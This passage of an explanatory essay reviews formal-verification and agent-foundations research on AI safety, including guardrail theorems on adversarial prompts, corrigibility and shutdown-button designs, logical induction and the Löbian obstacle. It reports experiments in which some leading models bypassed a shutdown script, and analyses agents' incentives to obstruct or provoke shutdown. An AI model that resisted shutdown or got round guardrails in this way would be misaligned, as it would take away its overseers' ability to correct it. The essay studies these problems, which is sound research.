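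In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to AI. They imagined a program that runs another program, *T*, and harms people if, and only if, *T* stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do. They then assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world, and concluded that no algorithm can contain it.

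This conclusion depends on how they defined containment. Their control strategy has to stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not. A strategy that also blocks some harmless actions does not count as containment, even if it keeps everyone safe. They correctly inferred that in practice people must accept some rate of error, but the errors need not include letting a harmful program through. A checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe will err only by rejecting some safe ones.

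An ordinary laptop can also run any program that fits in its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues observed in a 2016 preprint of their paper that people use smartphones every day without any proof that opening an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubted that the same practical confidence would be justified for a machine that learns and adapts, which is a reasonable worry but does not follow from the theorem.

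It is also unclear whether Rice's theorem covers harmfulness. The same program, with the same outputs, may be harmless on a desktop computer and deadly when someone connects it to a weapon. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine is contained or moral.

### Who checks the checker?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raised a different difficulty in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016). He argued that a proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checks it, and that the checker needs a checker of its own, and so on without end. In practice the chain usually stops at a person, whose brain nobody can verify. He concluded that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

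The argument shows that people cannot be certain, as Muehlhauser had already said, but not how much doubt remains. A proof checker can be short enough for experts to read in full, and separate teams can write their own. If two checkers each miss one faulty proof in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in a million. Yampolskiy thought that repeated checking could give people as much assurance as they were willing to pay for, which is hard to reconcile with calling AI unverifiable.

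He also quoted Klein's remark that nobody can verify the safety of a system whose behaviour is truly unexpected, because "you just don't know what it will do". Yet people can prove things about behaviour they cannot predict. Kasparov could not foresee Deep Blue's moves, but a programmer could have proved that all of them would be legal. In the same interview, Klein conceded that a system that reasons for itself might be made safe if its designers could show that its reasoning is sound and explore where it leads in the situations they expect.

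### The NIST result

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a new proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, which it described as extending Kurt Gödel's work to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. According to NIST, Vassilev's proof shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that developers use to stop a model from answering harmful requests, and an adversarial prompt is one written to get past them.

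The theorem itself is narrower. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, a paper that *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026, considers a policy that blocks an infinite set of prompts. A checker *C* takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* proves it. The theorem states that for every such checker there is a true statement *T* for which

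*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*.

It assumes an ideal AI system with unlimited computing power that accepts prompts of any length. A companion theorem makes the same claim for systems with limited prompt length.

The statement *T* in the proof is "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*", where *x* is a blocked prompt and length is measured in bits. The argument comes from a 1974 paper by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Suppose a checker could verify *T* for an *n* of one million. A programmer could then write a program that tries every prompt with every possible proof until the checker accepts a proof, and then prints that prompt. The program would need a fixed number of bits for its instructions, plus about 20 to write the number one million. If the fixed part is well below a million bits, a program shorter than a million bits prints a prompt that was proved to require a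 longer one, which is a contradiction.

The truth that the checker cannot verify is therefore about how far someone could compress the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. Vassilev concluded that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow, because the theorem is also true of a filter that blocks every prompt. The proof of the companion theorem also has a gap, because *T* is false in one of the proof's two cases and the theorem requires a true statement.

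NIST recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Experience supports this advice even without the theorem. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credited Vassilev's paper as an inspiration and stated the limit more carefully. Hasan proved that a sound formal system cannot prove, for large enough *n*, both that an AI's action complies with a policy and that describing the action takes more than *n* bits. He inferred that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant action. But the system may still be able to prove compliance and fail only on the claim about complexity. For example, if the policy requires a car's stopping distance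 to be shorter than the gap ahead, a program can check that by arithmetic, however complicated the scene is.

Hasan recommended that each action come with its own proof of compliance. Some fixed program would have to check those proofs, so his remedy could not work if his inference were correct.

### Programs built to have a proof

Yudkowsky's reply about chips and bridges also applies here, because a designer needs only one program and a proof about it, not a checker that can judge every program. The LessWrong post *Design, Implement and Verify* points out that Rice's theorem applies equally to the property "adds 2 numbers".

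*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) turns this reply into a proposal. Designers would start with operations they have proved to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which would let them build infinitely many systems with that property.

One of their designs simply pairs a neural network with a second program, the judge, which examines the network's result. If the judge rejects the result, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. The network always finishes its calculation because it has a fixed number of layers. As long as the judge also always finishes, the system can produce only outputs that the judge approves or that its designers approved in advance. The proof works for any such network, including one that nobody understands.

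The restriction has drawbacks. The judge takes time to run, and the default answers make the system less useful. More seriously, the proof is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues assumed that someone could supply one that captures human values. A judge that looks at one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many steps. Melo and colleagues noted that their guarantee no longer holds when a network runs in a loop, as an AI agent does, because the loop may never end. They proposed forcing the system to stop after a limited number of steps, which would rule out some long-running work.

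Designers who require a proof of safety would also have to give up some safe programs. Suppose a program is safe if it never produces a forbidden output. If every safe program had a proof of its safety from some fixed set of axioms, one could check any program by searching for such a proof while running the program on more and more inputs to look for a forbidden output. One of the two searches would eventually succeed and settle whether the program is safe. Rice's theorem rules out any method that always settles this, so some safe programs have no such proof.

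The engineering is expensive too. Klein told MIRI that programmers should design software for verification from the start, because verifying it afterwards costs far more and may reveal serious problems too late to fix. Heiser's estimates assume that the cost of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification, so ten times the size means a hundred times the cost. Dividing a system into ten separate modules could ideally cut that cost to a tenth, but this works only if the modules do not depend closely on one another, and today's leading AI models are not built from such modules.

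Some critics think the restriction would also make an AI lose its generality. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and could not deal with machines meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system can keep a certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it does, and is therefore no longer general. In reply to Melo and colleagues, he accepts that any single finite system can be checked in principle. But he points to a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can recognise every statement that is true of all finite systems. A machine that rewrites itself might become any of these systems.

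These arguments are again about arbitrary programs and arbitrary changes. The sealed-off Linux on seL4 can run any program that fits in its memory, including programs that rewrite themselves, and the integrity theorem holds for all of them. A self-improving AI could reject every change that came without a proof. It would reject some good changes, and Löb's theorem would be an obstacle when it had to trust its successor's proofs, but it could still work on any kind of problem.

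The property being proved largely determines what a designer has to give up. The kernel can enforce integrity without analyzing the programs it runs, because it only has to check each attempt to change data against a list of permissions. A machine could not use such a list to determine whether a plan to stop an epidemic will do more good than harm.

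## Which theories did proponents say were missing?

Nobody can prove that a machine makes good choices without first defining what a good choice is for a machine in its position. The formula for expected utility looks like such a definition, but it takes a lot for granted. It assumes that the agent has a sensible probability for every outcome, that it knows what each action would change, and that it has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Soares and Fallenstein built MIRI's research agenda largely around cases in which those assumptions fail. The agenda comes down to six questions:

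- How can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself?
- How should it compare the action it will take with the ones it won't?
- How confident should it be in a conclusion that it has had no time to check?
- How can it judge a successor more intelligent than itself?
- How can its makers build it so that it does not resist correction?
- How can it learn what people value?

MIRI called this line of research agent foundations. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could start on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered more for safety than for capability, and that nobody could safely leave to a future AI. For example, a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers would be a poor choice to design the safeguard against deception. Soares and Fallenstein left program verification, which they considered "absolutely crucial", to the researchers already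 working on it. Verification also depends on solving these problems, since a verifier needs a specification to check a program against.

None of the six has a complete answer. Researchers have solved idealised versions of the first three, for agents that have unlimited time or can read each other's code. They have reformulated the problem of correction several times and solved restricted versions of it. They still do not know how to find an agent's goals inside its model of the world, which is part of the first question.

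### Learning about a world from the inside

The standard theory of ideal prediction comes from the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. An agent receives one bit at a time from its environment and has to predict the next one. The environment can be any computer program. Before seeing anything, the agent gives each program *M* the weight 2^(−*ℓ*(*M*)), where *ℓ*(*M*) is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight, which is a precise form of the rule that simple explanations deserve more credence. Each time a bit arrives, the agent discards every program that would have produced a different one. After a sequence *x*, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

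P(1 | *x*) = W(*x*1) / W(*x*), with W(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*M*)),

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with *x*. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictions converge on the true probabilities for any source that a computer could simulate. No computer can run the method itself, because it would have to know what every possible program does.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the theory from prediction to action, with an ideal agent that he called AIXI. The environment is now a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations, each with a numerical reward. AIXI considers every sequence of *h* actions and takes the first action of the sequence that maximises

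Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*M*)) × *R*(*M*, *a*₁ … *a*ₕ),

where the sum runs over the programs that fit everything AIXI has seen so far, and *R* is the total reward that *M* would return for those actions.

Both definitions place the agent outside its environment, and the two affect each other only through the agent's observations and actions. A real machine is part of the world it is trying to predict. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example of the problem this causes. Suppose that designers make Solomonoff's method feasible to run by considering only programs that take at most *t* steps between observations. The predictor must take more than *t* steps to run all of them. Any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must therefore also take more than *t* steps, so the predictor assigns a probability of zero to its own existence.

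Soares also describes a game that Hutter's framework cannot express. The agent may take one prize from a box of ten, but it could also crack the box open and take them all. Cracking the box requires a lot of computation, and the box destroys its contents if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's hardware. The result depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on which action it picks, but AIXI's environments respond only to actions.

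Researchers have since modelled the ideal agent as part of its world. In 2015 a group at MIRI gave AIXI a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs even when those programs consult the same device. It answers at random when a definite answer would create a paradox. An agent with this device can also predict other agents like itself. A year later, Jan Leike and two colleagues from the MIRI group showed that a computer could approximate such an oracle through successive guesses that eventually settle, although nobody could tell when they had settled.

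A more obvious repair is to apply Solomonoff's method to the agent's actions and observations together. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved that this can fail even in a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, because for some sequences of actions the predictor never settles on the pattern. They assumed that an adversary picks the actions and do not know whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself, so the failure may not matter in practice. They also proved that, with a technical correction to the probabilities, the method learns every deterministic world.

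In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, designed ideal agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They proved that such agents can form consistent beliefs about one another while considering every computable universe.

These results largely answer the agenda's question for agents with unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this condition a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat self-improvement. An agent that can already compute anything it needs has little to gain from a faster version of itself, yet friendly AI research is mainly about agents that improve themselves. The problem remains open for agents smaller than their worlds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, recast much of the agenda around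 this difficulty. The agents it describes have to use models that fit inside the world being modelled and reason about themselves as physical objects whose parts can change or work against each other.

### How much diamond is there?

AIXI would have another limitation even if it could model itself perfectly. Its goal is to receive rewards, and rewards arrive as observations. If the reward goes up whenever a camera shows smiling faces, an agent as capable as AIXI may get the most reward by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the lens. People usually care about what happens in the world rather than what the camera shows.

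To keep moral philosophy out of the problem, Soares considers an agent whose only goal is to make diamond. The goal seems objective, since its score is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. But the agent's model of the world is a program learned from observations, and nothing in that program is necessarily labeled "carbon atom". To compute the score, someone has to find the part of the program that represents atoms.

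This becomes harder when the agent's model of physics improves. Suppose its designers wrote the goal in terms of atoms, and the agent then discovers quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not fundamental. An accurate quantum model must still contain something that corresponds to atoms, just as an atomic model contains something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be complicated and have borderline cases, and an agent that maximises its score has a reason to look for ones that are easy to produce.

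Soares calls this the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a theory. The standard theory doesn't solve it, because AIXI never has to look inside its model to see whether it has succeeded. Peter de Blanc made a preliminary study of the problem in 2011, but no one has found a general method since. Diamond is also an easy case compared with goals such as human welfare, which raise the same problem in a much harder form and are difficult to specify in the first place.

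### Playing against an exact copy

Expected utility also requires an agent to know what would happen if it took each available action. For a deterministic program this is an odd question, since the program will take only one of them. The prisoner's dilemma shows why the answer matters. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself and receives the following payoffs:

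| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

Causal decision theory, the orthodox view, evaluates an action by its effects and holds everything else fixed. The agent's move has no effect on the copy's move, so the theory recommends defection, which earns 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. But the two players run the same program on the same input, so they will make the same move. The only possible payoffs are 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and an agent that follows the theory gets 1.

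The main rival, evidential decision theory, treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the copy's. If the other player makes the same move with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − 2*p*, so cooperation wins whenever *p* is above 3/4. In the agenda's example, the opponent matches the agent's move 98% of the time, which makes the values 1.96 and 1.04. The theory gives the right answer here, but the philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that it promotes "an irrational policy of managing the news", since it can favour an action merely because the action would be a good sign.

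Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of what they called logical counterfactuals. The theory would determine what else would be different if a program gave an output other than its actual one. But the program's actual output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different one creates a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of this kind.

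A precise solution exists for a narrower case, in which the players can read each other's source code. The simplest method is to cooperate only with an opponent whose code is identical to one's own. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot. It defects against an opponent that has the same strategy but is written differently. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because two players that simulate each other never finish. Barasz and colleagues instead studied FairBot, which searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise.

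When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem equally consistent. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, implies that they cooperate. It states that if a formal system can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", it can also prove *S*. Let *S* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *S* has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. The formal system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove *S*. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

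FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, as long as the axioms of arithmetic prove no falsehoods. It can also cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different axioms. Its weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, getting a payoff of 2 when it could get 3 by defecting.

A second program, PrudentBot, corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in a stronger system, which adds the assumption that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. By Gödel's results, ordinary arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, so PrudentBot needs the stronger system. PrudentBot exploits the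 unconditional cooperator and still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

These are complete results, and two members of the team wrote a program that checked them. They also answer the agenda's question of what should count as a copy if the opponent runs the same algorithm in another language. They do not help with the opponent that matches the agent 98% of the time, because FairBot would find no proof that this opponent will cooperate, so it would defect. A practical version can search only for proofs up to some length, but Barasz and colleagues note that mutual cooperation still occurs if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, extends the approach to agents with limited resources. Barasz and colleagues also found several obstacles to defining a best program of this kind.

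Recent work has continued in two directions. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot to show how programs that respond to each other's code can sustain cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues designed agents that can cooperate with a copy of themselves without seeing any code. These agents learn from experience that similar agents behave similarly, and they treat their own choices as evidence about what others will do. This approach suits AI systems that share an underlying model, but it relies on evidential reasoning and so is open to Lewis's objection.

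### A known machine with an unknown output

The agenda's example of logical uncertainty is a box containing an elaborate mechanism. A ball dropped in at the top comes out of one of two chutes. A person may be unsure which chute because they don't know what is in the box. Or they may know exactly how the mechanism works and still be unsure, because it is too complicated to follow.

Probability theory deals only with the first kind of doubt. By its laws, if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a sensible person who has not calculated the digit would put the probability at about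 10%.

An agent faces this kind of doubt whenever it considers the results of a plan or the behavior of a piece of software. It needs reasonable probabilities before it finishes the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues defined "reasonable" using a stock market in which each mathematical sentence is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a sentence on day *n* is the share's price that day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds proved sentences to a public list.

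Traders may buy and sell at these prices. On day *n*, a trader can use any strategy that a computer could produce in a time limited by some fixed power of *n*. To value a trader's holdings, one considers every assignment of true and false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if the set of values

{V(*n*, *w*) : *n* = 1, 2, 3, …; *w* not ruled out by day *n*}

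has a lower limit but no upper limit, where V(*n*, *w*) is the net value of the trader's purchases and sales up to day *n* under the assignment *w*. In other words, the trader risks a finite amount and can gain without end. The logical induction criterion is that no such trader exploits the market.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share each day. Once the proof appears, every share is worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever, having risked only what it spent before the proof. A reasoner that meets the criterion must eventually raise the price.

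Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet the criterion for any process of deduction. Each day, their algorithm looks for prices at which the traders it is considering have almost nothing to gain. One difficulty is a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, because everyone should buy it below that price and sell it above. They avoided the paradox by requiring traders to respond gradually to price changes, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

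Many properties of good reasoning follow from the criterion. Every probability converges, because a trader could profit forever from a price that kept rising and falling by buying low and selling high. In the limit, the probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability, with 1 for every provable sentence and 0 for every disprovable one. The reasoner also learns patterns long before it can prove them. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, the reasoner eventually becomes confident that the next output will be one of those numbers, well before anyone could finish running the program. If the late digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, it also learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

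This is probably the strongest result to come out of the agenda, because a single condition yields nearly everything that earlier researchers had asked for separately. Garrabrant and colleagues still called it a partial solution and described their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing time and cannot decide which questions deserve more thought. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor limits on how long that takes. A reasoner can satisfy the criterion and still be badly wrong about any particular sentence at any given time. The criterion therefore does not guarantee that an agent judging a single irreversible action will have a good probability by the time it acts.

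### The shutdown button

Even if all these theories were complete, programmers could still give a machine the wrong goal. They would then want to correct it, but an agent that maximises expected utility has a reason to stop them. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. They rejected the simplest remedy, penalising the agent for deceiving or obstructing the programmers. A capable agent would look for ways to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover, and the researchers thought it unwise to run a search that would do harm if it succeeded.

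They studied the problem through a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. A solution should make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, without giving it a reason to prevent or cause the press. The agent should also ensure that any machines it builds obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

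The natural first attempt is a utility function in two parts:

*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button,
*U* = *S* if somebody does.

*N* is the utility of the agent's normal task, and *S* is high if the agent shuts down and low if it doesn't. After a press, the agent will indeed shut down. The trouble comes earlier, because the agent can influence whether anyone presses. Suppose that the normal task is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with a probability of 50%. At a cost of 1 to the task, the agent can lower that probability to 10% or raise it to 90%. Its expected utility depends on *c*, the value that *S* gives to shutting down:

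| Value of shutting down (*c*) | Leave the button alone | Discourage the press | Encourage the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent obstructs its programmers if shutting down is worth too little to it, and if shutting down is worth too much, it tries to get itself shut down and might do something alarming to persuade them. It leaves the button alone when shutting down is worth about as much as carrying on. A fixed value for shutting down, *c*, cannot keep the two equal, because the value of the task changes as the agent learns and acts. If good luck raised the task's value from 10 to 30, an agent with *c* fixed at 10 would start to obstruct its programmers.

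### What indifference repairs

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, proposed a correction that changes along with the agent's prospects. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that takes the first action *a* receives *S* + *f*(*a*) after a press, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*].

The first term adds the utility the agent could have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The expected utility of *a* is then E[*N* | no press; *a*] whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent still shuts down after a press, because *f* depends only on its first action and so does not affect its choice of last action. It also will not give up anything, however little, just to make a press more or less likely. This technique is called utility indifference.

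The drawback of this repair is that, until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed that nobody will ever press it. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery. If making the machines obey the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent won't do it, because *f* compensates it for any loss under *S*. The same applies to any successor it builds, so shutdown could stop working after the first round of self-improvement.

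The agent can also gain an incentive to have its button pressed after bad news. Say its task is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean the coin had landed heads, so E[*N* | no press] rises to 10, and the agent builds the arm. Lewis's complaint about managing the news applies here too. An agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after every bad outcome to make people press it.

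Soares and colleagues thought that a better theory of counterfactuals might fix this second fault, which would make corrigibility depend on the agenda's unsolved problem in decision theory. They saw no comparable fix for the first. They also pointed out that *S* is hard to write. A machine partway through constructing a building should perhaps not stop immediately, but a machine that keeps running to finish safely has not shut down.

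*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by Koen Holtman, develops a later version of the repair and describes another gap. The repair does not cancel a reason to press or disable the button if that reason comes from the agent's normal task. Part of Holtman's remedy is to design the physical machine and its button so that tampering uses up resources the agent would rather spend on its task, such as making cars.

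### Newer designs

Two papers from 2025 come closer to meeting the full list of requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to convert an AI's goals into versions under which it accepts shutdown. The converted goals meet every requirement except the one about successors, which an extension of the method addresses.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that no single reward signal can meet all the requirements for corrigibility in every environment where the agent can switch itself off or overwrite its rewards, and where some catastrophes earn it points. He instead proposes five separate utilities, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He weights them so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on deference. With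 these weights, the best policy in a one-round game is always to wait for a person's approval before acting. He extends the guarantee to agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, and bounds the chance of a violation when the agent has learned the five utilities imperfectly.

The one-round proof is sound, but the result is close to its premise because the design gives its highest reward for waiting. The agent still maximises a single weighted sum. The impossibility result does not apply in the one-round game because that game has no action that overwrites the rewards. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and his guarantee of benefit assumes that people switch the agent off whenever carrying on would be worse. He also uses the halting problem to prove that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary tampered-with agent will stay corrigible, although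 checks over a limited period are feasible.

A different approach drops the assumption that an agent can rank all outcomes. Thornley, a philosopher who studied the shutdown problem at Oxford, presents it as an engineering puzzle for decision theorists. He proposes agents that have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent should have no reason to delay its shutdown, because it doesn't prefer a long run to a short one. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents of this kind to collect coins in simple grid worlds, and the agents learned to be almost perfectly neutral about how long the game lasted.

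Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this neutrality can make an agent forgo large gains. If the agent can press a button that makes the game longer, it will choose the shorter game half the time, however many coins the longer one offers. Soares and colleagues had already noticed a similar tension and raised the still unsettled question of how much an agent should give up to keep its shutdown working while it otherwise pursues its goal.

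### Is shutdown really so hard?

Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as difficult as its proponents believe. Thornley had proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, an agent that prefers what happens when it keeps running will try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares at all about human preferences should conclude from people's urgent requests to stop that carrying on may be disastrous. He thinks the existing arguments rely on the unproven assumption that a dangerous agent would lack this concern.

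He is right about the gap in the arguments, but his reply works best for agents whose goals are already roughly right. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner feeling of satisfaction, and which might learn that drugging people is the most efficient way to do it. When the programmers try to turn it off, it understands that they are dissatisfied, and its goal gives it a reason to keep drugging them. Programmers need a shutdown button most when they have specified the goal badly, and nobody can tell in advance how much an agent with such a goal would care about their requests.

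Experiments offer some evidence about whether present-day AI resists shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, bypassed the script in 88% to 95% of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance. Thorstad takes this as a sign that much of the behaviour came from unclear instructions, which is plausible, since the models had been given a task to finish and no indication that stopping mattered.

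The experiments measure whether a model follows an instruction to stop, while Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no incentive to avoid stopping. *The Veto Variable* (September 2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

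## Can a machine prove that its improved successor is safe?

A machine can prove many things about a program before running it. But if it acts only on proofs, a theorem of logic prevents it from approving a successor just because the successor reasons the same way. Researchers have found several ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback and applies only to idealised agents.

The question was central to friendly AI because proponents expected people to build the first highly capable machine and that machine to build the rest. Soares and Fallenstein argued that if a machine becomes superintelligent by rewriting itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on how well the original machine judged its own changes. *Embedded Agency* treats this as part of a wider problem that people also face when they build an AI more capable than themselves. In both cases, an agent has to entrust its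 goals to another that it does not fully understand.

### The Vingean principle

A parent has to judge its successor by general facts, such as what the successor is trying to do and how it reaches its conclusions. It cannot work out what the successor would do in every situation and check that each action is acceptable, because a successor whose every move it could predict would not be any smarter. Yudkowsky and his collaborator Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict a mind greater than their own. The agenda's artificial general, unlike its drone, poses the same problem, because its programmers would need grounds for trusting the way it makes plans.

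Soares and Fallenstein studied the problem in formal logic because people already use logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They did not expect a real machine to reason only by proof.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A design for a self-improving machine that acts on proofs already existed. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that starts with two programs. One deals with its surroundings and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its initial code, its utility function and whatever its makers know about its surroundings. The searcher generates replacement code and possible proofs until it proves a "target theorem" of the form

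*U*(switch to the new code now) > *U*(keep the present code).

The machine then runs the replacement, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proved that the first change the machine accepts is the best one available to it, a surprising result for a search that stops at its first success. This is because keeping the present code includes continuing to search. If the search were going to find a better replacement soon enough, waiting would have the higher utility and the target theorem would be false.

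This result depends on the axioms, and the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. People adopt improvements without proof all the time, so Schmidhuber was too quick to dismiss this limitation on the grounds that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". A machine that passed up all unproven improvements might be safe but not very useful. Its usefulness therefore depends on which improvements it can prove to be valuable, and this is hard to prove for a successor of its own kind.

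### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the difficulty in a draft paper, which Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves successors much like itself, which do the same in turn, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest agent of this kind fails, and Fallenstein and Soares (2014) worked through the failure in detail in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*.

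Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest another action, together with a proof that this action is at least as good as the default. The proof has to be in a fixed theory *T*, a set of axioms and rules of inference. If a simple verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action; otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that the theorems of *T* are true can see that this agent never chooses anything worse than its default.

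Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor of the same design, with a default action just as safe. The parent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its default action or some action *b* for which it has found a proof in *T*.
2. If it takes the default, nothing is lost.
3. If it takes *b*, then *T* proves that *b* is at least as good as the default.
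4. Therefore *b* is at least as good as the default.

The last step also assumes that what *T* proves about such actions is true. People make this assumption without noticing, but the parent has to prove it in *T*. The parent cannot check *b* itself because, by the Vingean principle, it does not know what *b* will be.

Write □*S* for "*T* proves *S*". The missing premise is then □*S* → *S*. Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, states that

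if *T* proves □*S* → *S*, then *T* proves *S*.

So *T* can establish the premise only for statements that it already proves.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves □*S* → *S*, and add to *T* the assumption that *S* is false. The enlarged theory proves that *T* does not prove *S*. If *T* does not prove *S*, then adding "*S* is false" to *T* cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This means that assuming *S* is false leads to a contradiction in *T*, so *T* proves *S*.

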